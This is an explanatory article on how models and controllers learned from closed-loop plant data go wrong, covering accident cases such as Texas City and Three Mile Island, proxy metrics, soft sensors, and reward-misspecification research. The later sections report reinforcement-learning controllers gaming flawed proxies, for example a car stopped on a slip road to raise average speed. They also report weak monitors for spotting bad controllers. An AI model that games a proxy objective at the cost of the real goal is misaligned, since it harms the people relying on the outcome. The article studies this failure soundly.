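None of these errors shrinks with more data. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports that a neural network trained to map recorded inputs to recorded outputs, as if there were no controller, can miss the true plant even with infinite data, because the feedback loop carries noise into both the inputs and the outputs. Most of the standard "subspace" algorithms, which are commonly used to fit linear models of a plant's internal state, also give biased estimates on closed-loop data, according to *Regression techniques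 for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013).

The simplified loop somewhat overstates the problem because it leaves out time. A real controller responds to earlier measurements. If each disturbance vanished before the next action, the action would be independent of the disturbance present when it was taken, and a plain regression could recover g. But in a plant, a change in feed may last for hours, so actions can still be correlated with the disturbances present when they are taken.

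The bias tends to be small when the inputs vary enough to be informative and little of that variation comes from disturbances fed back through the loop, according to *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019), a paper on electrical loads. The bottom row of the table is such a case. A plant that changes product grade every day for commercial reasons may have records nearly that good, if those reasons are unrelated to the disturbances.

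### Actions the old controller never took

A learned controller has to compare the action the plant took with actions it might have taken. If the old controller always responded to a given state in the same way, the records contain no data on the alternatives.

Steege, Hartmann and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Neural Controllers for Dynamic Processes without Exploration*, met this problem at a German waste incinerator that produces 30 tonnes of steam an hour. The group, from Ilmenau Technical University and the firm Powitec, wanted a neural network to control the speed of the moving grate that stirs the burning waste. They ruled out learning by trial and error because a controller that performed badly or explored too much could seriously damage the plant. Instead, they trained the network offline on seven days of records from the conventional controllers.

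Steege and colleagues train a network to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s, and the controller picks the action with the highest Q. The old controller had used only a few of the possible actions in each state, so the network's values for the others were whatever its fitted curve happened to give. They draw two reward curves that fit the recorded actions equally well but differ elsewhere and lead to completely different behaviour. If the network wrongly gives a single untried action the highest value, the controller will choose it.

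Their remedy was to add invented data. They grouped similar states, looked for actions that never occurred in each group, and added an artificial example of each with a value below the lowest in the group:

Q_new = min(Q) − offset

An eight-day trial then compared the network trained on the enlarged set, which chose an action every five seconds, with the conventional PID controller. Steam output deviated from target by an average of 1.45% under the network and 1.61% under the PID controller, and the largest deviations were 16.1% and 22.2%. Carbon monoxide fell from 12.77 to 11.21 mg per normal cubic metre, and nitrogen oxides hardly changed. The improvement is tentative because waste varies from day to day and the paper reports no measure of that variation.

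The version without the artificial examples did far worse, continuously holding the steam more than 15% off target, and the team cancelled its trial. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the same omission made the network drop the pole after 5 steps, while the version with artificial examples kept it up for all 15,000.

The artificial examples contain no information about how the untried actions would perform. Some of those actions might be excellent, but the low scores discourage the controller from trying them. Retraining the simulated controller on records from both the PID controller and the first network did help, reducing its control error from 0.0575 to 0.0469. One plausible reason is that the two controllers respond differently to the same state, so their combined records cover more actions.

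### Why held-out records pass the wrong model

In Box's reactor, the held-out batches also run at 10 when clean and 12 when impure, so the misleading line predicts them without error. At the incinerator, both reward curves would pass a test on held-out data.

The wrong model can even do better on this test, in which case an engineer who keeps the model with the smallest error will discard the right one. In the row of the table with σ_r = 1, the estimated effect is 1.2 and the true effect is 2. On fresh records under the same controller, predictions that use the estimate have an error variance of 0.80, compared with 1.00 for predictions that use the true effect. The estimate predicts better because the controller adjusts the reflux to counter the disturbance. The reflux therefore carries information about the disturbance, and the estimated slope includes that information.

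Prediction error on such records measures how well a model predicts purity when the reflux is observed to be at u. The optimiser needs a prediction of what the purity will be if we set the reflux to u. The correct predictions are the same only if the choice of u had nothing to do with the disturbances.

A better test uses held-out data from a period when the plant's actions were chosen differently. If the engineers had disconnected the controller and moved the reflux at random, with σ_r still 1, the error variance would have been 1.64 for the wrong slope and 1.00 for the right one. Plant databases usually record whether a loop was in automatic or manual mode, and Siang and colleagues advise checking this before modelling. But data from manual periods can have the same problem, as in Box's reactor, which had no automatic controller. An operator who raises the reflux when purity falls is also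 acting as a feedback controller.

### Moving the plant on purpose

The most direct remedy is for engineers to create the missing variation themselves. In a step test, they move one input by a chosen amount and record the response. Dedicated tests are ordinary practice in process control, and *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) notes that they typically supply the data for plant models. The risk of learning the wrong effect is greater when a team skips these tests because years of ordinary records seem sufficient.

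Box (1957) had earlier proposed evolutionary operation, in which a plant's own staff routinely make small changes to the conditions during normal production, so that the process produces information as well as product. He argued that laboratory work cannot replace this, because scaling up a process can shift and distort the relation between conditions and yield, and further laboratory work only leads back to the laboratory's optimum.

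In the invented reactor, the staff could toss a coin for each batch and, on heads, add 1 to the pressure they would otherwise have used. Impure batches would then run at 12 or 13, which still suppresses the frothing. Because the coin toss is independent of the impurity, the difference in average yield between heads and tails estimates the true effect of pressure.

With 30% of batches impure, yields have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so measuring the slope to within a standard error of 0.5 takes about 84 batches. That is precise enough to distinguish −2.5 from zero comfortably. Halving the extra pressure to 0.5 would disrupt each batch less but raise the number needed to about 336. Recording which batches frothed would cut both numbers sharply, because in this example the impurity causes all the scatter. The result would apply to pressures between 10 and 13, not to 8.

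Engineers can do this with the controller running by adding a known signal r to its output and analysing the response to r rather than to u. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) points out that safety or cost may rule out open-loop running, and that some plants are unstable without control. In the reflux example, purity changes by g/(1 + gk) = 1 for each unit of r, however small the signal. An engineer who knows that k is 0.5 can solve for g and get 2. A smaller signal disturbs the product less but needs a longer test.

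This "indirect" method depends on knowing the controller. If k is really 0.6 and the engineer still uses 0.5, the answer comes out at 1.67. The "joint input-output" method avoids this problem by also measuring how far the reflux moved per unit of r, then dividing the output's response by the reflux's. Nonlinear plants are harder because the noise passes through the controller and then through the plant's nonlinear response. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), which works on the indirect method, cautions that for these plants a signal that is strong relative to the noise does not by itself guarantee an accurate model.

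### Using what engineers already know

Engineers can use causal assumptions without losing production. Piping and instrument diagrams show which equipment can affect which, and Siang and colleagues suggest combining causal graphs (diagrams of what influences what) with the knowledge of plant staff. If engineers know and have measured every common cause of an action and an outcome, they can compare records in which those causes were alike and only the action differed.

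Both conditions are hard to meet. Box's impurity was harmful because nobody suspected it, and no diagram would have included it. Measuring it would not have been enough, because no two batches had similar impurity levels but different pressures. Prior knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives a small example in which open-loop data determine a system's parameters uniquely but closed-loop data do not. It concludes that whether closed-loop data suffice depends on what the engineer knows about the system and its controller, and on which inputs can be excited.

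The easiest check uses only the model. An engineer changes one action in the model, holds everything else fixed, and compares the predicted response with the one expected from physics. A distillation column model fails if it predicts that more reflux lowers purity. A model also fails if its predictions don't depend on its action inputs, as happened with one learned model of a chiller plant. If the model is nonlinear, the engineer has to repeat the check across many operating states, because the predicted response may have the right sign in one state and the wrong sign in another.

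The check works only if the engineer knows roughly what effect to expect. It catches the estimates of −2 and 0 in the reflux table but misses 1.2, which has the right sign and a believable size. Each extra unit of reflux actually raises purity by 2, so an optimiser using 1.2 would raise purity further than intended and use extra heat. In Box's reactor the check might catch nothing, since a chemist may have no firm view on whether pressure should raise or lower the yield. The chemist would then need the coin-toss experiment, with its 84 batches, to find out.

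## What has happened in real plants when a measurement parted from the quantity it stood for?

The boiler and the frothing reactor are made-up examples, but accident investigations provide real records, sometimes minute by minute, of what an instrument read, what was really happening and what people did. In the two best-known cases, people were acting on readings from ordinary instruments. These cases are good evidence of how a proxy can diverge from the physical objective and how long trained staff may keep trusting it. They can't show how often learned models fail or whether an optimiser would have made things worse, although for one of them it is possible to work out what an automatic controller would have done.

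| Case | Proxy | Physical objective | Kind of proxy | What acted on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas City tower, 2005 | Level reading | Liquid in the tower | Instrument | Operators |
| Texas City site, before 2005 | Injury rate | Safety from fires and explosions | Formula | Managers with targets |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Pressuriser level | Water in the reactor | Instrument | Operators |
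| Data centre (invented numbers) | Power usage effectiveness | Energy used for a given amount of computing | Formula | Anyone trying to lower it |
| Two units at a Slovak refinery | Soft sensors | Product composition | Learned model | Nothing (a test on past records) |
| Timber kiln (simulated) | Moisture reading | Moisture in the wood | Simulated instrument | The simulated drying process, with AI agents watching |

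### Texas City: a level gauge that ended up measuring density

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 52-metre-tall distillation tower after a maintenance shutdown. Its level transmitter covered about 1.5 metres within the bottom 2.7 metres, and no instrument measured the level above that. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) gives both the transmitter's readings and the true levels, which investigators calculated afterwards.

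| Time | Reading (% of span) | Level implied by the reading (m) | True level (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight | 99 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88 | 2.6 | 30 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80 | 2.4 | 43 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78 | 2.4 | 48 |

The reading fell while the tower filled because of how the instrument works. A weight called a displacer hangs in the liquid, and the transmitter measures how much of its weight the liquid supports. While the displacer is only partly covered, the liquid supports more of its weight as the level rises. Once the displacer is fully submerged, the support depends only on the liquid's density.

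Workshop tests after the accident indicated that a submerged displacer would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water, and proportionally less in a lighter one. By the time the tower overflowed, the liquid at its base had reached about 150°C, where its relative density is about 0.55. The reading should then have been 0.55/0.705 = 78%, which is what the operators' screen showed at 1:04. So for most of the morning the "level" was tracking the liquid's temperature. The data sheet that technicians should have used to calibrate the transmitter dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different fluid. A correct calibration would have kept the reading at 100% as the liquid heated, but the transmitter still could not have distinguished a level of 3 metres from one of 48.

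The operators had reasons to believe the reading. The written procedure called for a level of 50%, with the outlet valve on automatic control, but they ran the level much higher during startups because too low a level could cut the flow to the furnace and shut the unit down. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the level had gone above the transmitter's range. That morning, the operator at the control board closed the outlet valve because he believed he had instructions not to send the heavy product to storage. Liquid then flowed in for over three hours with almost none leaving. He watched the reading fall from 97% to 79%, as he expected while the tower warmed up, and he thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range.

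When the pressure rose at 12:41, the crew attributed it to overheating at the bottom of the tower, which had happened in earlier startups. They vented some gas and cut back the furnace. The board operator also began to open the outlet valve, but this initially made matters worse because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The contents expanded and spilled over the top at 1:14. Relief valves sent the liquid to a stack that had no flare, and a vapour cloud formed. The explosion at 1:20 killed 15 people and injured 180.

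A separate high-level alarm failed to sound, the glass for viewing the level had been unreadable for years, and no automatic shutdown existed, so nothing directly contradicted the transmitter. But at 10:10 the flowmeters showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was wrong, and the true flow was probably zero, but even at face value the two readings implied that liquid was building up at 15,900 barrels a day, or roughly 2,000 barrels over three hours. The control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

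An automatic level controller might have done better with the same faulty gauge, depending on its setpoint. The calibration figures allow a rough calculation for this hypothetical case. With the liquid hot, the gauge reads 78% of the true level until the liquid reaches the top of its span, then stays at a reading of 78% however much higher the liquid rises. A loop set to 50%, as the procedure required, would have settled at a true level of 50/0.78, or about 64% of the span, which is safe. A loop set to 85% would have closed the outlet to raise the level and kept it closed while the tower filled, because the reading could never exceed 78%.

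The same error is therefore harmless at a low setpoint and disastrous at a high one, and the operators' worry about the furnace gave them a reason to raise the setpoint. An optimiser penalised for furnace shutdowns, with no better gauge, would have had the same reason. This is an inference from the instrument's calibration, not something that has happened with a learned controller.

Towers have overfilled at other refineries too. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes a 1994 accident at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where liquid entered a tower for several hours with the outlet shut while the instruments for valve position, level and outflow all gave operators misleading readings. Nine months after the Texas City explosion, BP overfilled another tower during a startup at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, where a newly installed level transmitter had failed.

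### The injury rate at the same refinery

Texas City also had a proxy that people were trying to improve. BP judged safety there largely by the rate of personal injuries, and in July 2004 the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" rate to a visiting executive. Yet hazardous material escaped from the equipment 607 times in 2004, up from 399 in 2002. Three major accidents in 2004 killed three people.

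An injury rate mostly reflects common accidents such as falls. Explosions are so rare that a plant can neglect its equipment for years without the rate changing. The fault was in the objective, so counting injuries more accurately would not have helped.

This case is closer to Goodhart's original subject than the tower, because people had an incentive to focus on the measure. Consultants who surveyed the site shortly before the explosion reported that managers watched individual safety more closely because it "counted" for or against them, while the consequences of neglected equipment might fall on a successor. It's hard to say how much of the decline this explains, because worn equipment leaks regardless of what managers measure, and BP had also cut the refinery's fixed costs by nearly a quarter in 1999.

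One remedy is to add process safety to the targets, and the refinery had tried something similar. It tracked the share of process-safety tasks, such as repairs recommended after an incident, that staff completed by their due dates. The share was 95% in 2002 and 79% in 2004. The manager responsible for process safety said it had fallen since the refinery dropped the measure from its bonus formula in 2003.

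The 95% figure alone doesn't settle whether to restore the bonus for closing tasks. Such a bonus may produce more repairs, more paperwork, or some of each, and the figure doesn't show which the refinery had been getting. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that maintenance staff could close a job without completing the work, and that a task to review the relief valves had been closed because of an engineer's mistaken belief.

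### Three Mile Island: an accurate reading of the wrong thing

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the gauge measured the tank's level roughly correctly, but people drew the wrong conclusion from the reading.

The reactor's cooling circuit holds water at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. A tank connected to the circuit, the pressuriser, contains water with steam above it. In normal running this is the only steam in the circuit, so the water level in the pressuriser rises and falls with the total amount of water in the circuit. The control room had no instrument for the water level around the reactor core, and operators relied on the pressuriser level instead.

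Let W be the total volume of water, V the volume of the circuit outside the pressuriser, S the volume of any steam in that part of the circuit, and A the pressuriser's cross-sectional area. Ignoring changes in the water's density, the level in the pressuriser is

L = (W − V + S) / A

While there is no steam outside the pressuriser, the pressuriser's level exactly follows the volume of water in the coolant system. If water elsewhere in the system starts to boil, the steam pushes water into the pressuriser. The level then rises whenever the volume of steam grows faster than the volume of water shrinks.

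Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's circuit, and a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that it had closed. According to the presidential commission under John Kemeny that investigated the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. But the level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators' training had taught them never to let it fill completely, because they would then lose the steam cushion that controls the pressure. Within about five minutes of the start of the accident, they had shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

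The gauge went to the top of its scale while the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, in the first 100 minutes. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, the water fell below the top of the core, and about half of the core melted.

The operators were controlling a proxy, though they weren't optimising it mathematically. They saw a high level and reduced the flow of water, which is the correct response in an intact circuit. An automatic loop with the same rule would have reduced the flow sooner.

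More records from normal running would not have exposed the problem either, because S is zero in all of them. In a soft sensor fitted to those records, the pressuriser level would have been an excellent predictor of the amount of coolant. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the failure was extremal. Other instruments provided the missing information, since pressure and temperature together show whether water can boil, and the pressure was falling.

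A similar event had occurred 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose, and operators cut back the injection. That reactor was running at low power, and the staff found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

### A ratio that improves while the power bill rises

A formula can mislead even when all its inputs are measured accurately. Data-centre operators commonly judge their buildings by power usage effectiveness, the total energy the building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A value of 1 would mean that cooling, lighting and electrical losses used no energy.

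The ratio is flawed because its denominator counts the electricity used by the servers' own fans as computing. In an invented example, the servers draw 1,000 kW and the cooling plant 300 kW, so the ratio is 1,300/1,000 = 1.30. When the operator lets the air in the building run warmer, the cooling plant's demand drops to 270 kW, but the server fans speed up and add 40 kW. The ratio improves to 1,310/1,040, or about 1.26, although the building draws 10 kW more and does no extra computing.

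The ratio is 1 + C/E, where C is the power used for cooling and E is the power drawn by the servers. If the fans add 40 kW, E rises from 1,000 to 1,040 kW. The ratio then improves as long as C stays below 0.3 × 1,040 = 312 kW, but total power falls only if C drops from 300 kW to below 260 kW. Between 260 and 312 kW, the building uses more power and gets a better score. Above 300 kW, the cooling plant also draws more power than before.

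The ratio can also worsen when a building uses less power. Suppose the operator of the original building switches off idle servers that draw 100 kW, and the cooling demand falls by 20 kW. The total drops from 1,300 to 1,180 kW, but the ratio rises from 1.30 to 1.31.

Counting the servers' fans as overhead fixes the first problem. If the fans drew 60 kW of the original 1,000, the servers' electronics drew 940 kW. Dividing total power by 940 kW gives 1.383 before the change and 1.394 after it, so the measure now rises with total power. The second problem remains, because power drawn by idle electronics still counts as useful. Fixing that would require a measure of the computing done, which is much harder to define than power use.

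This example is a calculation, not a documented case. Whether a particular building falls in the bad range depends on how strongly its server fans respond to warmer air. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a speed increase of only about 19% raises it from 60 to 100 kW. An operator can check by recording total power before and after changing the air temperature while the servers do the same work.

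### Soft sensors tested on the following year's records

Evidence about learned proxies in real plants is less dramatic. *Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* (Mojto, Ľubušký and colleagues, 2021) compared soft sensors on about two years of records from each of two units at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. In the first unit, a distillation column separates propane and similar light hydrocarbons from heavier ones, and the sensors estimate the main impurity in the bottom product. The refinery's existing sensor was a weighted sum of the pressure and temperature at the bottom of the column and the reboiler heat per unit of feed. The second unit treats heavy oil with hydrogen. Its existing sensor used a single input, a pressure-compensated temperature of the kind King and Linsley describe.

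Mojto and colleagues fitted six alternatives to the same data. All are weighted sums, but they differ in whether and how they limit the number of inputs or the freedom of the weights. Ordinary least squares imposes no limit. Principal components and partial least squares compress the inputs into fewer combinations. LASSO penalises large weights, which reduces many to zero, and subset selection searches for the best small group of inputs.

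They tested every sensor in two ways. In one, they fitted the sensors to the earlier half of the records and tested them on the later half. In the other, they split the records at random 50 times and averaged the results. The table gives the typical (root mean square) errors, where lower is better.

| Sensor | First unit, later half | First unit, random half | Second unit, later half | Second unit, random half |
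| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refinery's existing sensor | 0.117 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.105 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.184 | 0.086 |
| Principal components | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.103 | 0.087 |
| Partial least squares | 0.104 | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.085 |
| LASSO | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.145 | 0.086 |
| Subset selection | 0.099 | 0.106 | 0.190 | 0.086 |
| Subset selection, cross-validated | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.182 | 0.087 |

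In the first unit, the three-input sensor did well only over roughly the last 19 laboratory samples, when conditions in the unit seem to have changed considerably. It stayed close to the laboratory results while the more elaborate sensors drifted away from them. Over the whole of the later half, however, its error was the second worst of the seven. This unit therefore shows that the ranking can reverse when conditions change, not that simple sensors are better.

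The results from the second unit favour simplicity more strongly. On the random split, the one-input sensor was the worst of the seven, and the other six were almost indistinguishable. On the later half of the data, it was second best, while the subset-selection sensor, which used 15 or 16 inputs, had more than twice the error it had on the random split. A random split puts samples from every period in both halves, so it tests a sensor only on conditions like those in its training data. A refinery that chose its sensor by this test would have rejected the one-input sensor.

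The one-input sensor had problems too. Its estimates had begun to deviate from the laboratory results after changes in feedstock and operating conditions, and the plant's managers did not know why. A common remedy is to reset the constant term in the formula whenever a laboratory sample disagrees with the estimate by too much. In the later half of the first unit's records, 20% to 30% of samples would have triggered a reset, depending on the sensor, while in the second unit 75% to 85% would have.

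The new sensors controlled nothing during the test, so optimisation of their estimates caused none of this drift. The feed and the operating conditions changed for other reasons. An optimiser acting on one of these estimates would make further changes and would tend to pick settings that the estimate overrates. Errors would therefore probably be larger than those in the table, but the study can't show by how much. Mojto and colleagues suggest that the sensor based on principal components, which had the lowest error on the later half in both units, could be used for monitoring, and that a sensor with fewer inputs would suit optimisation or advanced control better.

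The way they cleaned the data may also have shrunk the region it covers. After removing the shutdowns, they used a statistical method to discard readings far from the bulk of the records. This removed 6,917 of the remaining 30,854 data points (about 22%) in the first unit and 10,023 of 29,917 (about 34%) in the second. Many of these may well have been instrument errors, but others may have been accurate readings of a plant in an unusual state.

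### A drifting moisture sensor and the agents that missed it

In the refinery study, laboratory samples revealed the drift. A trial at RISE, Sweden's state-owned research institute, tested whether AI agents could notice a faulty sensor by themselves. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reports that the agents monitored a simulated timber kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within fixed limits. When a simulated moisture sensor gradually began to give wrong values, none of the AI models identified the fault. No alarm went off, and the false readings led to damage to the simulated wood.

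The proxy here was a simulated instrument, and the learned models were supposed to catch its failure. The trial is therefore evidence about AI as a supervisor, not about an optimised learned proxy. The evidence is also limited, because Elektroniktidningen does not name the models or give the number of runs, the speed of the drift or the other readings available to the agents. Without those details, it's impossible to tell whether the agents overlooked a clue or had none to find. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, seems to favour the second explanation, saying that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see.

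RISE responds by telling such agents what each sensor measures, where it sits, what unit it uses and which values are reasonable. A temperature of 50 degrees, for instance, is normal in a timber kiln but may indicate a serious fault in a cooling system. This context should help with a mislabelled or broken sensor. It seems less likely to help with slow drift, which also affects sensors in chiller plants, because a drifting value can stay reasonable the whole time.

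Suppose, with invented numbers, that the kiln should stop when the wood reaches 12% moisture, but the sensor has drifted and now reads 4 percentage points too high. When the sensor reads 12%, the kiln stops, but the wood is at 8% and may already have cracked. The reading would look normal to an operator because it has the right unit, comes from the right place and matches the target.

An agent needs a second way to estimate the same quantity to catch the error. It could compare the reading with the weight of a sample board, which gets lighter as it loses water, or with the amount of water that has left through the kiln's vents. At Texas City, the two flowmeters could have provided this check, but the control system never subtracted one reading from the other.

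## What do experiments show when a proxy is optimised step by step?

A plant uses a proxy only because it cannot measure the physical objective from moment to moment, so nobody there can plot one against the other. In a simulator, researchers can define both the proxy and a "true reward" that stands for the physical objective. They train a controller on the proxy alone and check the true reward as the optimisation gets stronger. In most of these experiments the proxy is a formula rather than a learned model, so they mainly test what happens when the written objective leaves something out or weights it wrongly.

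### True reward that rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in many small artificial worlds in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Each world has a set of states, a few actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. Some are square grids, from 2 × 2 to 14 × 14 cells, on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Others add a cliff that the agent may slip over. Still others branch like a tree or connect up to 512 states at random.

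For each world they drew two reward functions at random, R₀ and R₁, and set some of the values to zero. R₀ served as the true reward. The proxies were ten blends of the two,

R_t = (1 − t)R₀ + tR₁

so a small t gives a proxy close to the true reward and a large t gives one that has little to do with it.

A number α controlled how hard the agent optimised the proxy. In one method, the agent earned the proxy reward plus α times the randomness of its choices. With a large α it acted almost at random, and as α shrank it concentrated on the actions that earned the most proxy reward. In the other method, the agent picked each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the most proxy reward it can collect after taking that action. The two methods gave similar results.

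Karwowski and colleagues rescaled the true reward so that the worst possible policy (rule for choosing actions) scores 0 and the best scores 1. They then measured how far the true reward had fallen from its peak when optimisation pressure reached its maximum. The experiments produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward had fallen in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, optimising the proxy as hard as possible gave at least as much true reward as optimising it less.

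The 19.3% includes every drop, however small, and many were small. In a follow-up on randomly connected worlds, the fitted average drop was about 0.3% of the full range for agents that optimised only the next step's reward and about 1% for the most far-sighted ones. Drops were larger and began earlier when the proxy was further from the true reward. The number of states had no significant effect. All these rates depend on which worlds and proxies the experimenters sampled, so an engineer can't use them to estimate how often a plant's proxy will fail.

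### Why the turn comes at a limit

The geometric explanation is more useful for a plant than the percentage. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with earlier steps counting more. The total reward is a weighted sum of those frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimising a reward means moving through this solid in the direction that raises the reward fastest.

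In an invented example, a plant can run in modes A, B and C, and the optimiser decides what share of the time to spend in each. The modes' proxy values are 10, 8 and 0 per hour, and their true values are 6, 9 and 0. The optimiser starts with equal shares and adjusts them step by step to increase the total proxy value.

| Shares of A, B and C | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
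| 5/9, 4/9, 0 | 9.11 | 7.33 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 10.00 | 6.00 |

At first the optimiser replaces C with A and B, which score higher than C under both rewards. Once C runs out, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace B with A, which lowers the true value. The proxy was just as wrong about A and B at the start, but the error did no visible damage while there was still some C to replace.

Two angles determine whether the true value falls after such a turn. The shares must add up to 1, so only the differences between modes matter. Subtracting the averages leaves (4, 2, −6) for the proxy and (1, 4, −5) for the true value, and the angle between these directions is 30°. The angle between the proxy's direction and the line pointing straight out through the limit on C is 10.9°. In this example, the true value falls after the turn because the first angle is larger than the second. If the true values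 of A and B were 9 and 6 instead, the first angle would be 8.2° and the true value would keep rising to 9.

As optimisation continues, it meets more limits and changes direction at each one, and with each turn the proxy gains less per step. This is why Karwowski and colleagues expect failure late in optimisation. It also suggests that plants are exposed to this failure, since a real-time optimiser typically pushes a process until several constraints stop it.

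### What early stopping costs

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is known to be at most θ, the optimiser should stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's vector. Going further would reduce at least one reward that lies within θ of the proxy and so could be the true one.

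In the example with three modes, the length is √56, or 7.48, and with θ = 30° the threshold is 3.74. The proxy gains 7.48 per unit of distance while C is shrinking and 1.41 afterwards, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the optimiser when C reaches zero. The true value is then 7.33, compared with 6 after full optimisation. Running mode B all the time would give the highest possible value, 9, but no stopping point on this path reaches it.

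The rule can also stop the optimiser too early. If the true values of A and B are 9 and 6, and the engineer still knows only that the angle is at most 30°, the optimiser stops at the same place, where the true value is 7.67, even though continuing would have reached 9.

In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but stopping early usually lost some of the true reward. The table gives the share lost, as a range where the two methods of setting the pressure produce different results.

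| World | Average loss | Median loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |

Some runs did better because they stopped. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to the results from runs with a drop, and it implies that stopping gains as much as it loses when it prevents a drop of about a fifth of the full range. The fit is loose, but it suggests that most drops in these worlds were much too small to justify the rule on average reward alone. The rule makes more sense where a drop means damaged equipment.

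Plant operators also don't know θ, which the experimenters could calculate because they had written both rewards. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from occasional expensive evaluations of the true reward. If the estimate is too low, the rule may allow as much harm as unrestricted optimisation. The paper also sketches a procedure that pauses at the threshold, uses new information about the true reward to improve the proxy, and then resumes.

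### Abler controllers, worse outcomes

The artificial worlds are small enough to solve exactly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxies for four more realistic simulators and trained neural networks in those simulators by reinforcement learning. They measured optimisation pressure mainly by network size, which they varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

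| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks lower the true reward? | Was the change abrupt? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Road traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
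| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | No | – |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting | No | – |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic simulator, a network drives a few of the cars while a standard model of human driving controls the others. In one task, cars join a motorway from a slip road. Small networks merge and slow the motorway traffic a little. Networks above a certain size stop their car on the slip road and leave it there.

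A made-up example shows why average speed rewards this. Suppose 19 cars on the motorway travel at 27 metres per second when one car merges at 20, which gives an average of 26.65. If the merging car stops dead, the other 19 can travel at 30, and the average rises to 28.5. The people in the stopped car never get to work, so the average commuting time grows for as long as the simulation runs.

Behaviour in the epidemic simulator changed just as sharply. The larger network imposed restrictions sooner, before hospitals showed strain, and kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The proxy omitted the political damage from imposing restrictions the public saw no reason for.

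These jumps matter to anyone who tests a modest controller and then upgrades it. In four of the nine cases, the behaviour of small networks was of little use in predicting what larger ones would do. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating a visible trend is not enough. However, they judged each jump from a fairly small number of trained networks (their own later benchmark has 10 to 23 per proxy), so it's hard to say exactly how sudden the changes were.

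Other kinds of upgrade had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic controller choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the epidemic simulator, giving the controller better information through more infection testing also slightly lowered the true reward. Replacing a coarse valve or a slow analyser in a plant gives its optimiser more freedom in the same way, through finer control or faster measurements.

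Four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In the video game, a plane scores points by shooting enemies and passing checkpoints, while the proxy rewarded staying alive and not shooting. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and collected more points by surviving longer. Training for longer also puts pressure on a proxy. With the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although the table lists that proxy as harmless.

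Checking that a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably screen out bad proxies. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation for trained networks and for networks less than 1% of the way through training. It was usually lower for the trained networks but still strongly positive, even in cases where the true reward fell. Only the proxy that replaced commuting time with average speed had a negative correlation.

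They also tested whether a monitor could spot a bad controller by comparing its actions with those of a trusted one. One detector rated a bad epidemic controller as more suspicious than a good one 88% of the time, but did the same on one of the traffic proxies only 57% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Each of the detectors in their main results scored below 60% on at least one task.

### What counts as the true reward in a glucose controller

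The blood-glucose simulator is the closest of the four to process control. Every five minutes, a controller reads a noisy sensor and decides how much insulin to give a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Pan and colleagues used a medical measure of risk as the proxy. The true reward was based on the cost to a patient with little money, counting insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Larger networks lowered the risk further but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall.

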